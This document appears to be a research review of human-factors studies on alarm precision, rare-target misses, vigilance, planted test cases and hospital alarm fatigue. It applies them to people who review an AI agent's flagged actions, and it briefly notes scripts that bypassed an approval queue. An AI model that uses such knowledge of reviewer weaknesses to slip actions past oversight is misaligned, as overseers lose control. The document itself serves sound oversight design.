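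Schuler describes a "choice threshold", the level of performance at which people switch from cross-checking an aid to following it blindly. It probably isn't the same for everyone. In the simulated plant, the switch came between 70% and 90% precision for participants who had one other task, and between 50% and 70% for those who had two. A threshold measured on reviewers with time to spare could be too high for busy ones.

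Blindly complying with a mistaken flag usually does little harm, because the reviewer only rejects a harmless action. It can do more harm when the alarm comes with an explanation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) discusses earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, and most of them had not checked it properly. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training. An agent's statement that a folder is a misplaced backup might mislead a reviewer in the same way.

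### What people learn from experience

Most theories hold that false alarms make people respond less by reducing their trust. Wiczorek and Manzey question this explanation in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, partly because other recent research had failed to confirm the role of trust. Ignoring alarms can be a sensible use of time. In the first control-room experiment, people in the low-precision groups completed more of their other work than people who answered nearly every alarm. If reviewers are weighing their time in this way, urging them to trust flags may do little unless the flags become more precise or easier to check.

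Two other studies that Schuler reviews suggest that people's experience with an aid affects their response to it more than what they are told about it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) overstated or understated the reliability of an aid that was right 75% of the time, but this had no effect on how often people complied with it over the next two or four days. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) changed an aid's reliability partway through a task of classifying vessels. People slowly used the aid more when its reliability rose, but cut back by a larger amount when it fell. A team that improves a noisy detector may therefore have to wait before its reviewers take the flags seriously again.

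### Why 70% reliability is not a precision target

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. According to Schuler, they compared people's performance with and without an aid, using 35 data points from 20 studies. The line they fitted showed that people with an aid made worse diagnoses than people working alone when the aid's reliability was below 0.70. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so other features of the tasks and aids also mattered a great deal.

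It would be easy to conclude that 70% of an agent's flags should be true. But reliability in this synthesis is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including the harmless ones it correctly leaves alone. Using the earlier notation, where *b* is the base rate, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate,

**reliability = bR + (1 − b)(1 − F)**

The detector in the 1,000-action example correctly flagged 16 harmful actions and correctly ignored 931 harmless ones, so it was 94.7% reliable, although its precision was only 25%. In the 100,000-action example, the detector with 0.9% precision is 99% reliable, and one that never raised a flag would be 99.99% reliable. When harm is very rare, almost any detector exceeds the 70% mark, including useless ones.

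Applying the formula to the five groups in the control-room experiments gives a reliability of 61% for the group with 10% precision and 76% for the group with 90% precision. People's responses differed enormously between these two groups, even though reliability rose by only 15 percentage points while precision rose by 80.

### Two studies of aids prone to false alarms

Designers can usually trade misses for false alarms by moving a threshold, so it matters which kind of error does more damage. Two studies from the same laboratory at the University of Illinois gave different results on this question.

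Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to follow a target with a joystick while watching a gauge designed to be hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half the trials. Some students worked without an aid and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was right in 60% of trials, and its errors were either all false alarms or all misses.

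Students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. They took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with a perfect aid, and Dixon and colleagues think they were double-checking the gauge before responding. They still wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms. Their joystick control was also worse than in the groups with no aid or a perfect one, even before any alarm had sounded in a trial. The aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. False alarms seem to have reduced both their reliance (assuming all is well when the aid is silent) and their compliance (responding when it sounds an alarm).

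Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms did not reduce people's reliance on all-clear signals. In their first experiment, people relied heavily on green lights that were nearly always right, no matter how many of the red lights were false. Researchers still disagree about whether compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting an all-clear) are independent.

Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that student pilots did better when most of an alerting aid's errors were false alarms rather than misses. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a cockpit display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots used an aid that gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses per 80 aircraft, and another twelve used one that gave 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless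 traffic, and its tracking error was about 11% lower.

The *d′* values in the table measure how well people separated real events from everything else. Zero is chance performance, and higher is better. The two studies used different tasks, so scores are comparable only between aids in the same study.

| Aid | Reliability | Precision | Recall | People's *d′* with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 60% | 56% | 100% | 2.04 |
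| Dixon and colleagues, misses only | 60% | 100% | 20% | 2.61 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, balanced errors | 75% | 78% | 78% | 1.89 |
| Wickens and Colcombe, mostly false alarms | 75% | about 70% | about 90% | 3.38 |

Much of the disagreement between the studies may come from how much they changed precision. Wickens and Colcombe lowered it by only about 8 percentage points, and the pilots got an aid that missed far fewer conflicts. Dixon and colleagues compared aids with 56% and 100% precision. The 56% aid also sounded 72 times in 80 trials, while the other sounded only 8 times, so the students may have suffered as much from constant interruption as from low precision.

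Timing could explain part of the pilots' gain. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that when pilots responded more slowly, the aircraft had time to move closer, which made conflicts easier to judge. A reviewer would not get this benefit from waiting, because an agent's deletion command does not become clearer with time. Wickens and Colcombe also say that much of the improvement remains unexplained, and the comparison is between two groups of only twelve people.

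Wickens and Colcombe's result supports accepting some extra false alarms when most alarms are still true. They urge caution where precision is well below 50%, as it is likely to be for an agent whose harmful actions are rare. Even with the aid that had 56% precision, the students did worse than they would have done alone.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

An ordinary flag looks the same to the reviewer whether the detector's score was barely or far above the threshold. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one, so people could focus on the alarms that are most often true.

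Tests of likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely it is that an alert is real, have had mixed results. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a four-level alarm on six students over roughly 8,000 trials. The alarm helped only when the students' other task, tracking with a joystick, was difficult. St. John and Manes (2002) found that likelihood information made people more accurate at a visual search, but the searchers had no second task. In a simulated hunt for enemy submarines, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found that a likelihood alarm made people no better at distinguishing submarines from other objects, although it changed where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

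Wickens and Colcombe also tested alerts with a middle level, and found no general benefit. In their first experiment, pilots tracked about 7% worse with the three-level alert than with the two-level one. In the second, detection was worse when tracking was hard. This may be partly because the middle level, shown in amber, covered the cases that were hardest to judge. About half of the amber alerts were real conflicts, so pilots could neither ignore one nor act on it without looking.

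For an agent, the levels would probably differ more. Suppose the 65 flags in the 1,000-action example split into 20 red ones, of which 12 are harmful, and 45 amber ones, of which 4 are. Precision is 60% for red and 9% for amber. Reviewers might check the red flags more carefully than they would check 65 ungraded flags. But grading may only confine the cry-wolf effect to the amber flags, and if reviewers learn to ignore those, they will miss a quarter of the harmful actions that the detector found.

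Another option is to tell people how often an alarm is right. Schuler describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2009) in which people relied more appropriately on an aid for identifying friendly and enemy targets when they knew its precision. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) gave people an aid's hit rate instead and saw no improvement. That makes sense, because people can't work out from the hit rate alone how likely an alarm is to be true.

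The format of reliability information matters too. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out what a positive test result meant. The physicians were correct in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts of patients. A reviewer would probably find "4 of the last 45 flags like this one were harmful" easier to use than a recall and a false-positive rate. The gain from giving reviewers such information may be small, though. In Schuler's research, people given likelihood information adjusted to the alarm only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. If very few flags are true, accurate figures could also lead reviewers to start ignoring flags sooner.

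## Why rare targets and long sessions cause misses, and what planted test cases do

A reviewer who trusts the flags and checks every one can still approve a harmful action. Harmful actions may be so rare that the reviewer stops expecting them, the session may have gone on too long, or there may be too many flags for the time available. A more precise detector makes harmful actions less rare among the flags, and so does planting known harmful cases in the queue. Breaks and shorter shifts reduce the time on task. Fewer flags or more reviewers reduce the number each person has to check.

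Adding reviewers can give each flag more time without making true flags less rare. In the 100,000-action example, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 1,009 flags a day, of which 9 are true. One reviewer working eight hours without a break would have about 28 seconds for each flag. Four reviewers would have nearly two minutes, but still only 0.9% of the flags they saw would be true.

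### Missing what rarely appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among pictures of other objects, as an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of cases a person reviews that contain a target, so for someone reviewing flags it equals precision.

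There are two main explanations for why people miss rare targets. One is that they quit too early. After a long run of correct "no" answers, they search for less and less time, and eventually stop before they would have found the target. For example, a reviewer might approve a script after reading half of it. The other is that they adopt a stricter criterion and want more evidence before they call something a target. In that case, a reviewer might read the whole script, notice an odd path and approve it anyway.

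The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (*d′*) hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can mean that larger shifts were more likely to be published, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also rejects early quitting as the explanation, at least for searches of moving displays.

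The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. People who review flagged actions seldom find out, and Caruso and colleagues think experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces without it. Feedback seems to matter even more when people judge one item at a time. In a face-matching task they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to put more borderline items in the rare category. Judging a single shell command is arguably more like sorting, whereas finding the one dangerous line in a long script is a search.

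Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, although fewer than 1% of many agents' flags would be true. In one that did, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how rare each item was rather than how rare illegal items were overall. If 0.9% of flags are true and the true ones cover a dozen kinds of harm, any one kind, such as the deletion of a profile folder, might account for fewer than one flag in a thousand.

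### Mistakes people notice a moment too late

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argued that many of these misses happen because people get so used to pressing "no" that they press it just before they register the target. In their experiment, 20 participants searched 1,400 displays for tools, and half of the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

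| Displays with a tool | Misses, no correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

With the correction key, misses no longer rose reliably as tools became rarer, and 94% of corrections fixed a miss. People without the key slowed down after missing a tool even though nobody had told them about the mistake, so they had probably noticed it themselves.

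This explanation seems to hold for quick, easy searches. Chen and Howe's summary of later experiments, in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), reports that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their last answer or had to confirm their answers. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips explain radiologists' misses. Their participants averaged less than three seconds per display, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

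A reviewer who clears easy flags every few seconds may well make such slips. A system could hold each approved action for ten seconds and offer an undo button, which would disrupt routine commands very little. The undo button wouldn't help a reviewer who looked at the path and thought it was fine.

### Fifty cancers in a hospital's ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from volunteers looking at artificial pictures. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%.

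Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. Half the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 12% of those. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. So the cancers were visible, at least to someone who expected to see many of them.

The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the six knew they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. That difference could be chance, but it is in the direction expected if the radiologists used a stricter criterion in the clinic. Taken at face value, the figures imply a *d′* of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may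 therefore have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, as well as more reluctant to report it. Caruso and colleagues did not find this loss of discrimination across visual searches generally.

### Long sessions and large queues

The study of attention over long periods began in 1943, when Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). In his clock test, people watched a hand that moved in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped too far. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. They detected fewer jumps as time passed, a decline that researchers call the vigilance decrement.

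Someone who reports fewer jumps in the second hour may be seeing fewer, or may have become more reluctant to report them. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) points out that the detection rate alone can't separate the two. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) describes a 1970s review that found more than ten studies in which sensitivity held steady during a watch, and a series by two researchers, using a continuous clock test, in which it fell. The cause affects how much a break helps. Rest should restore attention, but it may do little for someone who reports less because they have learned that signals are rare.

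A reviewer answering flags is only partly like Mackworth's watchkeepers. In vigilance experiments the signal comes and goes, whereas in screening work, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the image stays until the expert moves on. A ten-second lapse can make a watchkeeper miss the signal, but it only delays a reviewer by ten seconds, provided the agent stays paused. The reviewer must also respond to every flag, while a watchkeeper mostly does nothing.

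The closer match is a developer who lets an agent run without prompts and watches the commands scroll past, ready to interrupt. Security analysts fall somewhere in between. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as monotonous and demanding of prolonged attention, but each alert waits for them in a queue. Nurses late in a shift and developers late in a coding session are probably better guides to how a tired flag reviewer performs than people watching a clock.

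Volume makes both of the other problems harder to manage. The reviewer with 28 seconds per flag has almost as much time per case as a fast radiologist, but more than ten times as many cases. Fleck and Mitroff put a radiologist's day at fewer than 100 images. Working longer to finish the queue adds time on task, and working faster leads to hasty approvals. But more time per flag helps only if the reviewer had too little. In one difficult baggage search, making people take longer did not reduce their misses.

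### Raising prevalence on purpose

That result comes from experiments that Wolfe and others published in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, they tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together, but only inserting short blocks of images in which targets were common raised the detection of rare targets. People searched 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 images, half with targets, interrupted the search, and people got feedback only during those blocks. Their misses on the rare targets fell to the level seen at 50% prevalence, but false alarms rose.

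Chen and Howe report that a second remedy in the same experiments, adding common decoys, helped people find rare targets if the decoys belonged to the same category as the targets, such as when both were tools. When a water bottle appeared in 44% of images, people were no better at finding a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, seeding a review queue with obvious attempts to send out passwords might not help reviewers notice mistaken deletions.

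Bursts also made professionals more willing to report a target and improved their sensitivity in two later studies, one with cervical cancer screeners and the other with airport staff (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*). But Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off over a few dozen cases, so they tested a steady supply of planted targets instead.

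The researchers compared planting with double reading, the practice at a breast screening service in Australia, where two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements. In the planting condition, only one person read each test image, which left time for planted images. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The participants were students and other young adults searching for a letter T or a fuzzy disc. The researchers told them about the planted images because a real clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

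Planting raised both hits and false alarms in this comparison. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence of better sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. In the first experiment, people also took much longer to decide that an image was clear (22.8 seconds against 13.5). Only seven pairs of people did the initial double reading in each experiment, so a modest benefit remains possible. Planting was also compared with using a second reader, which most approval queues don't have.

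A looser criterion could still be useful for reviewing an agent's actions, because rejecting a harmless action usually does less harm than approving a harmful one. Suppose reviewers changed as much as the radiologists' figures did between clinic and laboratory. They would catch 7.9 of the day's 9 true flags instead of 6.3, and wrongly reject 270 of the 1,000 false ones instead of 200. That is about 43 extra interruptions for each extra harmful action stopped, which would be worthwhile to prevent the loss of a profile folder but not of a file the agent could regenerate.

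A simpler way to get people to look harder may be to change the question they answer. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports three experiments with about 40 adults in each. The researchers asked people to pick out the item most similar to a target on every trial, instead of asking whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect shrank dramatically. An approval prompt could likewise ask the reviewer to mark the part of each command that could do the most damage. This would require no planted cases, though it would add a few seconds to every flag.

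### Projected threats at airports

Airports have planted test cases for years using threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real luggage. Regulators in many countries require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the technique is meant to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measure how many threats each screener catches. They say the feedback could plausibly improve detection, but they base this on research on motivation rather than on a trial with and without projection.

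Screeners can recognize some of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 of them to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the images and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

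Evans and colleagues planted real mammograms under invented names and numbers, adding them very slowly, and none of the radiologists who read them reported recognizing one as planted. Adding cases that slowly is easier when the aim is to measure misses than when it is to raise prevalence.

A planted agent action has to survive closer inspection. If the reviewer opens the folder that the action would supposedly delete and finds nothing there, the plant is obvious, so the team needs to create a convincing folder and files. The team also needs to ensure that the command can't run even if the reviewer approves it. Jarmak's audit found scripts that had bypassed their approval queue, which is a reason to test this safeguard separately.

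### A hundred planted cases a day

Planting changes prevalence according to a simple formula:

**new prevalence = (true flags + planted cases) ÷ (all flags + planted cases)**

If the team adds 100 harmful cases to the day's 1,009 flags, the reviewer sees 109 harmful actions among 1,109, so prevalence rises from 0.9% to 9.8% and the reviewer does 10% more work. Raising prevalence to 50% would take 991 planted cases, which would nearly double the reviewer's work.

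A prevalence of 10% may bring much of the benefit. Fleck and Mitroff's participants without a correction key missed 31% of targets at a prevalence of 2% and 19% at 10%. That improvement is more than half of what they showed at 50%. But busy participants in the control-room experiments ignored most of their alarms when precision was 10%.

Planted cases take up review time. Suppose the reviewer can handle only 1,009 cases a day, and flagged actions that nobody reviews go through. The 100 planted cases then displace 100 real flags, so the reviewer sees 909 of the 1,009. To stop as many harmful actions as before, the reviewer's catch rate has to rise by a factor of 1,009 ÷ 909, or 11%. If it rose from 69% to 81%, as in that comparison between 2% and 10%, the reviewer would stop 73% of the harmful actions the detector flagged, against 69% before. The missed reviews would cancel about 8 of the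 12 percentage points gained.

### Estimating the reviewer catch rate

Planted cases also let a team check whether reviewers decide correctly, because the team knows the right answer for each one. When a reviewer approves a real flag, the team usually doesn't know whether the action was harmful. Evans and colleagues suggested using their method for routine audits for this reason.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted cases. The estimate is 80%, and a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, Wilson's, gives the range of catch rates compatible with that result. Let *p* be the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96:

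**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

This comes to (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or 67% to 89%. If the detector's recall is 90%, the system catch rate is between 60% and 80%. If the reviewer catches 400 of 500 planted cases, the reviewer's interval narrows to 76% to 83%. The radiologists found 35 of 50 cancers, which gives an interval of 56% to 81%.

Fifty planted cases are too few to judge an individual reviewer. Someone who catches 45 isn't reliably better than someone who catches 40. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum on projected threats to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to screening. If a company set such a minimum at 75%, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% would fall below it by chance on about one in five sets of 50 cases. Reviewers could reasonably resent that, and a reviewer who resents the planted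 cases may put more effort into spotting them than into reviewing. It is unclear how common such resentment is among airport screeners. A team can reduce the risk by telling reviewers about the planted cases beforehand and pooling their scores. Evans and colleagues did much the same when they got the radiologists' consent and treated the whole practice as one observer.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If 17 of the 50 planted cases looked fake, the same share as at the airport, and the reviewer caught all of those, then the other 23 catches came from 33 realistic cases, a catch rate of 70% rather than 80%. Planting 500 cases of the same quality would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

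## What hospital alarms show

Nurses work throughout their careers with alarms that are about as imprecise as an agent's flags are likely to be, and a patient can die if a nurse misses one. A bedside monitor tracks vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit, when it detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when it loses a signal, for example because an electrode has come loose. A nurse then has to decide whether to stop what they are doing and go to the patient.

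### Correct alarms that need no action

A false alarm misreports the patient's condition, as when a wriggling child disturbs an oxygen sensor. Many other alarms are correct and still call for nothing. A child's heart rate may really have crossed the limit because the child is crying. The term "non-actionable" covers both kinds. (Security alerts have a similar category, the benign trigger, which matches its rule but has an innocent explanation.)

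Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured separately whether alarms at a children's hospital were valid and whether they were actionable. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physical state. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation with another clinician.

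| Alarms for clinical conditions | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, all types | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Intensive care, heart rate only | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Ward, all types | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| Ward, heart rate only | 87.2% | 0% |

Removing every invalid alarm would have raised precision in the intensive care unit only from 12.9% to about 17%. On the ward, precision would have reached 2.6%. Uncertainty flags have the same limitation because most of an agent's mistakes are harmless.

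In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 adults in intensive care, and nurse scientists classified 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms. According to Physician's Weekly, 93% of the genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

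### Why the published figures differ so much

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, citing four earlier publications. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies, in which the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards and from 3% to 13% in pediatric intensive care, and was 1% on a pediatric ward.

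Some of this variation reflects real differences between patients, but much of it comes from how researchers count. Klopfenstein and colleagues don't count examining the patient, changing the alarm limits or repositioning a sensor as an intervention, while Bonafide and colleagues do count calling a colleague to the bedside. Some studies relied on a nurse who was also caring for patients, while others had experts review video.

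The choice of which alarms to count can matter even more. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical alarms, such as a lost signal. If 20% of the clinical alarms and none of the technical ones had been actionable, the actionable share would have been 20% with technical alarms excluded and 3% with them included.

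A team that reports the precision of its agent's flags must make the same choices. For example, if a reviewer allows a deletion but asks the agent to make a backup first, the team has to decide whether that flag was correct.

### Two video studies at a children's hospital

Bonafide and colleagues mounted up to six small cameras in patients' rooms and filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children for a total of 210 hours. During that time, 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the 2,445 that concerned clinical conditions, 87.1% were non-actionable in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward.

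The researchers examined whether nurses responded more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters within |
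|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became far slower. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms there, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

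The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, probably from a few patients. The sample was also too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. They called the result consistent with alarm fatigue and said it needed a larger study.

They ran that study on a medical unit of the same hospital in 2014 and 2015, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. That is a precision of 0.4%, or one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video. This time the researchers had enough data to adjust for other factors, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

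Several other things did. The median response took 10.4 minutes overall, but these comparisons show how much it varied.

| Factor | Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other conditions: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | More than two patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
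| Family in the room | No: 6.3 min | Yes: 11.7 min |
| Earlier alarms from this patient | Some had needed intervention: 5.5 min | None had: 10.7 min |

Nurses also took 15% longer to respond with each hour of their shift. If that rate held, they would take about three times as long to respond to an alarm in the ninth hour as in the first.

### Fatigue or good judgment

The 2017 result makes fatigue a less likely explanation for the 2015 result. A patient who has set off 80 pointless alarms in two hours will probably set off another, so a nurse who finishes another task before checking may be acting sensibly. The 2015 study counted alarms from the same patient, so it couldn't distinguish a nurse who had stopped caring about alarms from one who had learned that this child kicks the sensor loose.

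Two other studies, both reviewed by Paine and colleagues, had conflicting results on whether nurses respond more slowly when more of their alarms are false. In the study by Voepel-Lewis and others, nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest, but response time was unrelated to how many of the alarms were false. In an older study of a cardiac unit, nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their alarms was valid.

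A null result over two hours is also weak evidence about what happens over years. Almost every alarm on the 2017 unit was non-actionable, so an experienced nurse had little left to learn from a few more hours of them. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the rest. This could mean that the cry-wolf effect builds up over months, or that new nurses haven't yet learned which alarms can wait. Comparing new and experienced nurses on actionable alarms alone would help separate these explanations, but 50 such alarms are too few.

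There is decent evidence that nurses sort alarms rather than just tune them out. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average and concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, observers followed nine nurses and asked for their reasoning. When the nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided 67% of the time not to respond without further assessment, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room.

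The observers didn't judge whether those alarms were accurate, so their study can't show that the nurses were right. The one-minute figure could also leave out some slow responses to real problems, because an alarm counts as actionable mainly when someone acted on it. If a nurse arrives late and the child has recovered, reviewers may well label the alarm non-actionable, even though the definition includes alarms that should have led to action.

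In a simulation reported in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, nurses working without any aid responded more slowly to actionable alarms (a median of 8.1 minutes) than to non-actionable ones (3.6 minutes). The patients were simulated, so the nurses may have lacked the history and surroundings they would use on a real ward to decide which alarm to answer.

Staff in the Swedish emergency departments also responded faster to severe alarms, confirming the most severe in a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms in 132 seconds. When the number of alarms rose by 50 an hour, confirmation took about 0.4 seconds longer for severe alarms and 10 seconds longer for the others. Part of the gap comes from the equipment, because staff have to silence a severe alarm by hand at the bedside, while a less severe one stops if the reading returns to normal.

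On balance, the type of alarm and what the nurse knows about the patient explain response times better than recent exposure to useless alarms does. This is reassuring for emergencies that set off a distinctive alarm, such as a lethal rhythm, but less so for dangerous events that set off an ordinary-looking one, because nurses may take ten minutes to respond.

### Reminders and warnings on a clinician's screen

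Hospitals and clinics also use software that interrupts clinicians with text, such as reminders that a patient is due for a vaccine or drug alerts that two prescriptions interact. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years.

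Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients and the number of visits made no difference.

A 30% drop is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept 0.56 per visit. A team faces the same trade-off when it lowers an agent's flagging threshold. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and didn't change anyone's reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable.

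They also tested whether clinicians become less likely to accept a particular reminder over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had an acceptance rate that started high and then fell. It was for flu shots, and later in the season more patients had probably already had one. But in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

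Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had first accepted it. For drug alerts, clinicians who overrode the first copy overrode later ones 99.9% of the time. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since a doctor who has already considered an interaction doesn't need to be alerted to it at every renewal. But the habit of overriding could carry over to an alert about something new.

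Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued may not reveal whether they still rely on alerts. Some of those interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused them no fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

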